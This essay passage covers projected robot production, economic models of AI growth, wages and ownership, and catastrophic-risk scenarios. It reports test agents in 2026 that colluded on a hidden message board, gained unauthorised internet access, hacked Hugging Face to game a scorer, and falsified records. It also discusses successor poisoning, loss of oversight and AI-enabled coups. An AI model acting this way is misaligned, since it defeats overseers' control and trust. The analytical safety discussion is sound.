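Robots can work well for years before they become common, which is another reason for caution. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* includes a sceptical account of a robot company whose hardware already worked well. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. The speaker guesses the reasons were the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the cost of maintaining them, and thin profit margins. AI engineers could help with reliability,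 though, and a robot that could do almost any job should be far more profitable.

### The fastest build-ups so far

The best precedents come from the Second World War. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, tanks about 4.5-fold, and synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, about 4.7-fold. At those rates, production doubled roughly every eight months for planes and every five and a half months for tanks and rubber. Davidson and Hadshar report that in peacetime, production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.

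Output of a single product can double in less than a year, even with human workers. But governments achieved this in wartime by redirecting the rest of the economy, for example by converting car factories to make military vehicles. An industrial explosion would require enlarging the steelworks, mines and power stations at the same time, and no country has doubled its whole industrial base in a year.

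Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids the world could make if demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They assume people run the expansion and mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots. The tightest limit they found is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Allowing for new reducer plants and robot factories, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Making 1.5 million a year would be about 30 times today's rate of roughly 50,000.

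Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI directs a rapid robot build-up, expects much more. In what appears to be his comment below *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving. From today's rate, production would have to double about every 25 days. Starting from 10 million a year, it would have to double about every eight weeks, still nearly three times as fast as wartime production of tanks or rubber did.

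No historical case can rule out a robot build-up that is nearly complete after 12 months, because superintelligence has never managed a factory. A superintelligence might avoid many of the mistakes and delays that slow people down. But Kokotajlo himself, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, treats physical infrastructure as the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists, and even with better planning, reducer plants, chip factories and power stations would take time to build. The evidence fits a build-up over several years better than one this fast.

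## What would happen to growth, wages and ownership?

Factories and robots that doubled in number every year or two could make a country enormously rich, but only if machines could do nearly all the work. Economists usually treat an economy as a large set of tasks. Much of their disagreement about AI is about what happens when machines become extremely good at some tasks but people still have to do the others.

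### Why physical work sets the limit

A hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs nurses. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for having none of another.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI makes a share *s* of all tasks *A* times as productive. If the workers and equipment on the other tasks stay where they are, output changes by a factor of

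1 / (*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*)

If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8 times its original level. By Amdahl's law, output can at most double, however much AI improves that half. If AI improves nine-tenths of tasks, output can rise to at most ten times its original level.

The ceiling is higher if people can change jobs. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same kind of formula but let workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. If machines do half the tasks at almost no cost, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and the ceiling doubles from two to four. If machines do nine-tenths, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and the ceiling is 100.

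| Share of tasks improved | Tenfold gain, workers stay | Tenfold gain, workers move | Unlimited gain, workers stay | Unlimited gain, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10 | 100 |

Like Binder's argument about leftover jobs, the columns in which workers move assume that displaced people can do the remaining work at once, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the first few years.

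*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to office work. It assumes that a third of American GDP pays for tasks that people could do remotely on a computer. If AI became infinitely productive at all of them and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by just under a fifth at 0.3, the value the paper prefers. If everyone who lost an office job became equally useful elsewhere, the gains would be about 125% and 80% respectively. These gains would be very large by normal standards, but they would happen only once.

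Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Most of their examples require someone to be physically present in a place not designed for robots. If machines could do that work too, 1 − *s* would fall to zero and the ceiling would disappear.

The elasticity is poorly known. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Substitution between tasks may be harder, because part of the measured flexibility comes from firms automating more tasks. At 0.75, infinitely productive office work would multiply GDP by 3.4 instead of 1.5.

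### Explosive growth or slow acceleration

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the modern version of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on everything else, so the parts of the economy that improve slowly limit overall growth. Growth can therefore stay modest even when automation is nearly complete, but it can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and new ideas.

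*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that output can take off before machines do every task if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, because rapid progress on some tasks can then make up for slow progress on others. Most of the evidence points to a lower elasticity, which makes the last few per cent of tasks disproportionately important.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about 50%. They argue, among other things, that AI workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as the economy can pay for them. More workers and machines produce more output, and part of that output pays for research that makes all the workers more productive. Ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and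 Besiroglu infer from American data that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If so, growth still accelerates even when doubling all the workers and machines falls well short of doubling output.

Another of their arguments requires no new technology. They estimate that, at 2023 prices, enough computing to match one human brain costs about $15,000. If software could use that computing as well as a person uses a brain, an economy that invested 20% of its income could grow by more than 30% a year. This calculation leaves out robots. By the same formula, adding a $100,000 robot for each worker would raise the investment required for that growth to about 83% of income, or 45% if each robot covered three shifts. Unless robots become far cheaper, the argument is much weaker for an economy that includes physical work, such as building houses, than for one limited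 to work like programming.

Jones and Tonetti, who start from history, expect less growth. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth came mainly from shifting more tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

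They project this process forward in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the second projection, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

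The historical part is less solid than it looks. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, partly by introspection.

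Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The objection has some merit, because both projections rely on rates of automation from a period when no machine could learn a new job from a few demonstrations. But an earlier start would not remove the weak links, so anyone who expects 30% growth by 2040 must also expect machines to be doing most physical work by then.

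In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. Large gains require machines to take over nearly every task, but someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one link.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the smallest well-known estimate. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years by the average cost saving on each, and calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points, so the result depends heavily on the inputs. Acemoglu also asked a narrower question, about the effect of AI tools over one decade, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would follow if AI could replace workers in general.

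Slow adoption is a separate reason to expect modest growth. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology changes the economy only as fast as organisations can adapt to it. Electric motors, for example, were little better than a central steam engine until factory owners changed the layout of the whole plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

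This argument fits physical work better than office work. A company can give its staff a better model overnight, but a robot needs floor space, maintenance, insurance and often a new production line. Unlike most technologies, AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising itself.

Laws might delay adoption further, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they could do so for long. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

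### When wages rise and when they fall

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. Automation pushes wages down because workers who lose tasks to machines compete for the tasks that remain. But it also makes the economy richer and encourages investment, so machines do more of the other work and each human task becomes more valuable. Wages rise as long as investment keeps up with automation.

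It stops keeping up when there are more workers for each remaining human task than machines for each automated one. Some people then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than a machine costs. With the simulations' initial capital, this happens when machines can do about 82% of tasks, up from 61% at the start. The paper's parameters imply that wages then fall to about 36% of their starting level.

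Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise steadily, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
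| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, which means doubling about every four years, while wages stay flat.

Even if there are always harder tasks left for people, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the same parameters, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse. These percentages depend on simplified assumptions about saving and technology. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes more generally that wages may fall even if full automation never happens.

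The fourth scenario is the most relevant if AI masters office work well before physical work. In the simulation, even electricians and nurses, whom everyone would still need, don't do well, because it treats workers as interchangeable and millions of displaced people crowd into the remaining jobs. If those jobs took years to learn, the people already doing them could earn much more for a while, and former office workers would do even worse than the average.

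Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to a world in which computers can do all valuable work with enough computing power. He assumes they can also control any machines the work requires. People can still earn a living because computing power has other uses. Suppose replacing a bookkeeper took computing power that could otherwise produce $20,000 worth of goods a year. An employer would then pay a bookkeeper at most $20,000 a year, however rich the economy became.

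In Restrepo's model, some work, such as hospitality and live performance, might stay human because the economy can grow without more of it. But the cost of the computing that could replace these workers limits their pay too, because employers would switch to machines if pay rose above that cost.

The transition to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and people have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and software limits automation, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated get large but temporary pay rises. The AI industry's shortage of chips suggests a more gradual transition, at least for now.

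Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work in the AI economy only if they earned at least as much there. This conflicts with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. The results differ because workers in an AI-free zone would need buildings, tools and land, which businesses in the AI economy would also be bidding for. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the yearly return on capital, before subtracting wear and tear, rises from about 16% to 50%. Workers who carried on as before would have to pay about three times as much to use their equipment.

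Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other finite resources limit output, though he thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh test a milder version of the problem by assuming that a tenth of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Faster research could offset some of the fall in wages, because better technology raises everyone's pay, including that of people who earn no more than a machine.

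Korinek and Suh's model is more convincing for the transition, because nearly every worker today depends on equipment and land that somebody else owns. In both models, once machines can do everything, wages follow the cost of running a machine rather than the growth of the economy.

### Owners, governments and low-wage countries

In the baseline simulations, labour starts with about two-thirds of income. In Restrepo's model, labour's share eventually falls to zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. This can happen without workers becoming poorer in absolute terms, because their pay stays flat while the economy grows.

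Jones and Tonetti get the opposite result if some essential tasks always need people. Machines eventually become so plentiful that their owners earn almost nothing from them, and nearly all income goes to workers. In a middle case, where machines take over ever more tasks but never quite all of them, the owners' share of income settles at a little over a third, close to where it is now. The few tasks that still need people therefore determine both whether growth explodes and who gets the income, although in the slower projection these differences take most of a century to appear.

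Even if AI could do all the work, it is hard to say how soon labour's share could collapse, because estimates of the world's computing power differ widely. On Restrepo's figures, it is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that it might run up to 100 million simulated workers. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it would match the world's workforce in the early or mid-2030s on Restrepo's figures, but could already have done so on Erdil and Besiroglu's.

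Owning a share of the machines would protect people from falling wages, but shares are distributed much less equally than pay. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to widen the gap, because a wealthy business owner could buy a fleet of them while people without capital would have to rent. People whose work nobody needs also lose bargaining power, both at work and in politics.

Landowners and mining companies could do even better than robot owners, because competitors can drive down what each robot earns by building more of them but can't create more copper deposits or land near a city. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, the resource's owners keep a constant share of output however much the economy grows, without investing anything.

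A shift of income from wages to capital would also affect governments, because they rely heavily on taxing work. In the United States, payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue, and individual income tax, which falls largely on wages, brings in about half. Suppose a country taxed wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. With two-thirds of income going to wages, revenue would be 25% of output. If wages fell to a fifth of income, revenue would fall to 18% of output, while more people would need support.

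Fast growth would restore the lost revenue. Output would have to rise by 39%, which would take two years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The danger is greater for a country that loses the jobs but doesn't get the growth because the machines and their owners are abroad. Governments could also tax capital more heavily, though companies can move data centres abroad more easily than workers can move. Land can't be moved, so taxing it would be more reliable. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, with the returns spread widely.

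Countries that depend on cheap labour have the most to lose. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in a 2021 paper that automation could reverse much of what developing countries had gained from joining the world economy. Low wages would give these countries some protection at first. A $30,000 robot that lasted five years and worked three shifts a day would cost $2,000 a year per shift, before power, repairs and interest. That is far less than an American factory worker earns, but a garment worker on $1,500 a year would still be cheaper.

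The protection may not last, because robots in other countries could take over the garment worker's work. Even if a shirt costs slightly more to sew with a robot in Ohio, American customers may buy it to save on shipping and delivery time. Her country would then lose exports without installing a single robot. Countries with valuable minerals could gain instead, so the effects would differ widely even among poor countries.

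### What has happened so far

The measured effects of generative AI on the whole economy are still small. In 2025, roughly one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and a higher share reported using it when asked about any business use. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

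Executives may not notice small gains, and GDP leaves out some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest the chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them. Even so, these findings fit slow diffusion better than a transformation already under way.

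The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. They initially estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs.

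The cause is in dispute, partly because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, and the gap remained. That rules out the explanation that firms with many exposed jobs did worse overall, but firms may still have cut junior programmers for other reasons, such as having hired too many of them.

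Graduate unemployment is weaker evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent American graduates at 5.8% in early 2025, well above the rate for all workers. But recent graduates had already lost their usual advantage over other workers before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Economists have studied industrial robots for longer, with mixed findings. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that each additional robot per thousand American workers between 1990 and 2007 reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Perlo and colleagues also cite research in which robots reduced employment. But Georg Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total hours worked across 17 countries, though less-skilled workers' share of employment fell. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues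 found that new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots.

These studies measured the effects of machines taking over a few tasks while people could still move to many others. They show that the losses can fall heavily on particular places and groups, and that new jobs do not always appear where old ones were lost. They can't show what would happen if the same machines could also do the new jobs. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first and then collapse, so several years of rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

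Growth figures have the same limitation, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy heading for full automation and one that will always need people grow at practically the same rate for the next 75 years. A more useful early sign would be whether workers who lose their jobs to machines find new ones that pay as well and last as long.

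## How could such systems cause a catastrophe?

Falling wages and concentrated ownership would do harm even if every machine did what its owner wanted, but the worst outcomes people fear from AI require something else to go wrong. A threat could spread before anyone had a defence ready, people could lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems, or an attacker could turn connected machines against the people around them. The evidence for these risks is uneven. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests, but the case for catastrophic risk from robots still consists almost entirely of argument.

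### When people have to make and deliver the defence

Rapid AI progress would bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Chan and colleagues expect the lost time to matter less in largely digital fields, where AI could speed up both attack and defence. Physical defences such as vaccines and spare parts are harder to speed up, because factories have to make them and people have to deliver them.

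Suppose somebody is always working on the next biological threat, and each one takes a year to design. The remedy takes a year to design and another year to make and deliver, so each threat has no remedy for two years, and people face two such threats at any time. Now suppose AI makes all design ten times as fast but leaves manufacturing and delivery unchanged. Each threat has no remedy for only about 13 months, but a new one arrives every five weeks, so people face 11 at once.

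These numbers are invented, and they somewhat understate what defenders can do, since defenders can stockpile protective equipment in advance and look for remedies that work against many threats. But defenders can fall behind even if they have the same AI as the attackers and every remedy arrives sooner than before. The order of discoveries also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that AI models capable of helping with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

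Digital defence also depends on people. An AI system might write a repair for a hospital's software in minutes, but staff would still have to test it and find a safe time to restart the equipment. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of delay. It is probably worst for small organisations with old computers and few technical staff, including some that run essential services such as water supply.

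The risk also depends on who has the best models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four months, which gives defenders with early access a short head start. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Defenders with access to the leading models would then be far ahead of most attackers. Anyone without that access would be badly exposed if a leading model escaped or its owner misused it.

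### How people could lose control

Even careful developers could build a system that pursues the wrong goal. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. The reward in training usually captures only part of what the developers want, so a model can learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in tests may behave differently in a new situation.

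Normally, when an AI system has a problem, somebody notices and corrects it. Automating AI research could make this harder, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to spot problems and gradually lose the skill to do so. For example, an engineer who approved a thousand changes an AI agent made to a training program probably doesn't know its oddities the way an engineer who wrote it would.

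Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can hire reviewers, slow down, or let AI do more of the reviewing, and competition favours the last option. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and armed forces that keep paying people to check AI's decisions could lose out to rivals that don't. But an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI for oversight, and recent systems have become harder to oversee.

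A flawed system could also pass its flaws to its successors. In the cycle that Yang and colleagues describe, a model gathers training data, chooses which examples to keep and helps to grade the results, and each round builds on the one before. Suppose the model is slightly more likely to keep answers that sound confident than answers that are right. The next model trains on those answers and develops a stronger bias toward confidence. If a model with the same bias grades the results, the scores rise and nothing appears to be wrong.

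This could happen without anyone intending it. A system with its own goals could also do something similar deliberately, by choosing data that would make its successor share those goals. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the successor and present it as a possibility. There is more evidence for the accidental version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, once raised its score by removing the markers its developers used to detect invented results.

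A flaw persists only if every check misses it, so a test that the model did not help write could catch it. Developers can also compare each model with older ones and return to an earlier version if something looks wrong. These checks work best when developers have time to run them between generations, and an intelligence explosion would leave very little time.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

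The clearest case of AI systems acting outside their limits happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each to work alone, but the agents found a way to communicate, gained unauthorized internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

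OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. After concluding that it couldn't legitimately solve its task, an agent set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 other agents were posting there within a few hours. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages over the following days.

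The agents quickly found a general way to cheat on the test. But they wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would reject answers that obviously came from cheating, so they worked hard to make the cheating look legitimate. In their written reasoning, the most common reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks.

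In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents created false records of their own actions. The false records that the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice. Agents also tried to change records afterwards, but the investigators saw no case of them altering the originals. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is partly reassuring, because the agents were trying to get a better score rather than gain power or escape permanently. But a method that hides cheating from an automatic scorer can also hide it from a person who reads the same transcript. The agents were also well organised, and some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

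The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators didn't examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how far the security damage went. They took no payment from OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is more than outsiders usually get.

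They established what the agents were trying to do but not what in the agents' training had made them so willing to do it. METR has called for independent investigations of such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't stop similar incidents as agents become more capable, so knowing the cause matters for prevention.

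In July, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so human error played a larger part than in the first accounts of the OpenAI case. Chan and colleagues also cite an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents' unsanctioned behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, but these incidents are weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work because developers were testing the agents' ability to hack.

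All of these incidents were digital. Neither Greenblatt nor Chan and colleagues describe an agent taking control of a robot, a vehicle or an industrial machine. This is only mildly reassuring about physical risks, because agents trying to get a good score on a software test had little reason to try to control a machine.

### Taking over connected machines

Anyone who takes over a robot's software can also control its physical actions. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, compares a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because it is already inside the home or workplace it could harm (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). Many robots might also run the same software and share the same weakness. An attacker who found that weakness could then take over many of them without breaking into each one separately.

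Vermeer and colleagues' threat table sorts attackers into individuals, organised groups and hostile states, and ranks harm from intimidation to catastrophic damage. An individual might use robots to stalk or assault someone and could, at worst, kill many people in one event. An organised group could carry out such attacks repeatedly, and a state could use robots on the scale of a war. The table includes only people and governments using AI, but elsewhere in the paper Vermeer and colleagues suggest that an AI system that had escaped human control could also carry out large-scale attacks.

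If robots had taken over most repair work, an attack through robots would also take away many of the robots needed to repair the damage, and there might be too few trained people left to replace them. The breakdown could then last long after the attack ended.

The paper is weaker on likelihood because it gives scenarios without probabilities and assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when such AI will arrive, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They point out that robots and users of AI tools vastly outnumber American federal employees and soldiers. This comparison is weak evidence of danger, because one security update can protect a million robots just as one flaw can expose them.

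Today's humanoid robots are too few and too clumsy to carry out the worst scenarios. Factory robots are far more numerous, but most are fixed in place. Cars, drones and the computers that control industrial equipment are a more plausible route to serious damage in the next few years, because they already exist in large numbers and don't need humanlike hands to be useful to an attacker.

AI could make such attacks easier to repeat. An attacker normally needs time to understand each kind of machine, but in Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how to program a robot within minutes. The researchers had given it permission and connected it to the robot, so the test didn't measure whether it could get past a machine's security. The result does suggest that the difficulty of learning to use an unfamiliar machine will protect that machine less than it used to.

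A more capable robot can do more damage if someone hijacks it. A hijacked humanoid with dexterous hands, unlike a hijacked vacuum cleaner, could do many of the things a person could. Vermeer and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots only the abilities their jobs require, though they acknowledge that such limits can have an economic cost.

### Would AI harm the people it depends on?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself. AI needs electricity, and people operate and repair the power stations. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Many of the people in that supply chain have unwritten skills they learned on the job.

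A very capable system might work out how to do all this without people. But it couldn't be sure without practising, and people would notice it making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Persuading or forcing the right people to help would also be difficult, because they are spread across many countries.

Vermeer also led a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team concluded that an AI system would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that made it possible, and get people's help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team thought a system lacking any of these four would fail.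 They judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible.

Automated industry would remove part of this protection. In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could maintain itself and keep growing if every person died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. He thinks it could take decades to restart chip production from machines and textbooks alone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on chip workers' unwritten skills because doing so would be profitable. If she is right, ordinary investment would remove this safeguard without anyone planning it.

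The protection would weaken well before it disappeared. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, with AI giving instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. Even if a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be very hard to control or deceive, but a few thousand would be much easier to manage and replace.

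An AI system could also need people's work without needing their consent. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND, that such a system could steal money and hire people, or manipulate what they believe. A technician can keep a power station running without knowing what the electricity is for. The Observatory also points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered.

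Rotterdam is a poor model for AI in one respect, because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI system would need soldiers, robots or loyal officials to do the same. But the reply is right that control takes much less than extermination. An AI system that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but it could still coerce them.

An AI could cause harm even if it didn't survive. AI Impacts concedes that a system without long-term goals might not care whether it doomed itself, but adds that such a system would have less reason to seek power. This answers the worry about a planned takeover, but it doesn't cover a system that causes enormous damage while pursuing a short task, or a person who uses AI as a weapon.

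An argument that depends on AI systems protecting themselves needs some evidence that they would. The agents that ended their own runs in July are a small piece of evidence that they might not, since they gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the group. But ending a run isn't much like dying when hundreds of copies of the same model are still running.

The dependence argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt sudden extinction while people still run the power stations and chip factories. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover that keeps people working, and no reason to doubt a catastrophe caused by ordinary misuse.

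### From a test incident to a lasting loss of control

AI may become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything. Chan and colleagues say this would give society more time to respond. A system that could break into computers but couldn't plan years ahead, win people over or keep its hardware running would be unlikely to hold on to power. But it could still do serious damage, and hacking is one of the AI skills that have improved fastest.

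Another reason for hope is that there will be many AI systems. If one went wrong, others could help find it and shut it down, and AI could also speed up safety research. The Hugging Face incident counts against this argument, because agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were working together within hours. But most of them were copies of one unreleased model doing the same kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would cooperate in the same way or report one another.

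Cheating on a test is also far from a lasting loss of control. To cause such a loss, agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to stop them, hide from people who were looking for them, have computing power that nobody else could switch off, and keep a common purpose as newer models replaced them. Greenblatt describes agents that passed work to one another and tampered with records, but nothing close to a loss of this kind.

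Bengio and colleagues worry that AI systems could copy themselves across the world's computers, as computer worms have long done. A worm can run unnoticed on an office computer, but today's leading models need racks of specialised chips, which are expensive and fairly easy to trace. That obstacle will shrink as software becomes more efficient. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has recently been halving every four and a half months. If the computing needed to run one fell at the same rate, it would drop to less than half a per cent of its present level in three years.

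Detection may be the more urgent problem. OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, even though its agents made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried to hide would be harder to catch, and their transcripts might no longer show investigators what had happened.

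## How could power move away from most people?

AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still be dangerous, because most people would not own it. A small group might use it to stage a coup. Or ordinary people might lose their influence over decades, without anyone planning it, as companies and governments came to need them less.

### Why rulers need people

Every ruler needs people to patrol the streets, collect taxes and keep the power on, and any of these people can refuse, stall or do the job badly. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, legislators had got in anyway and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

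Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest models.

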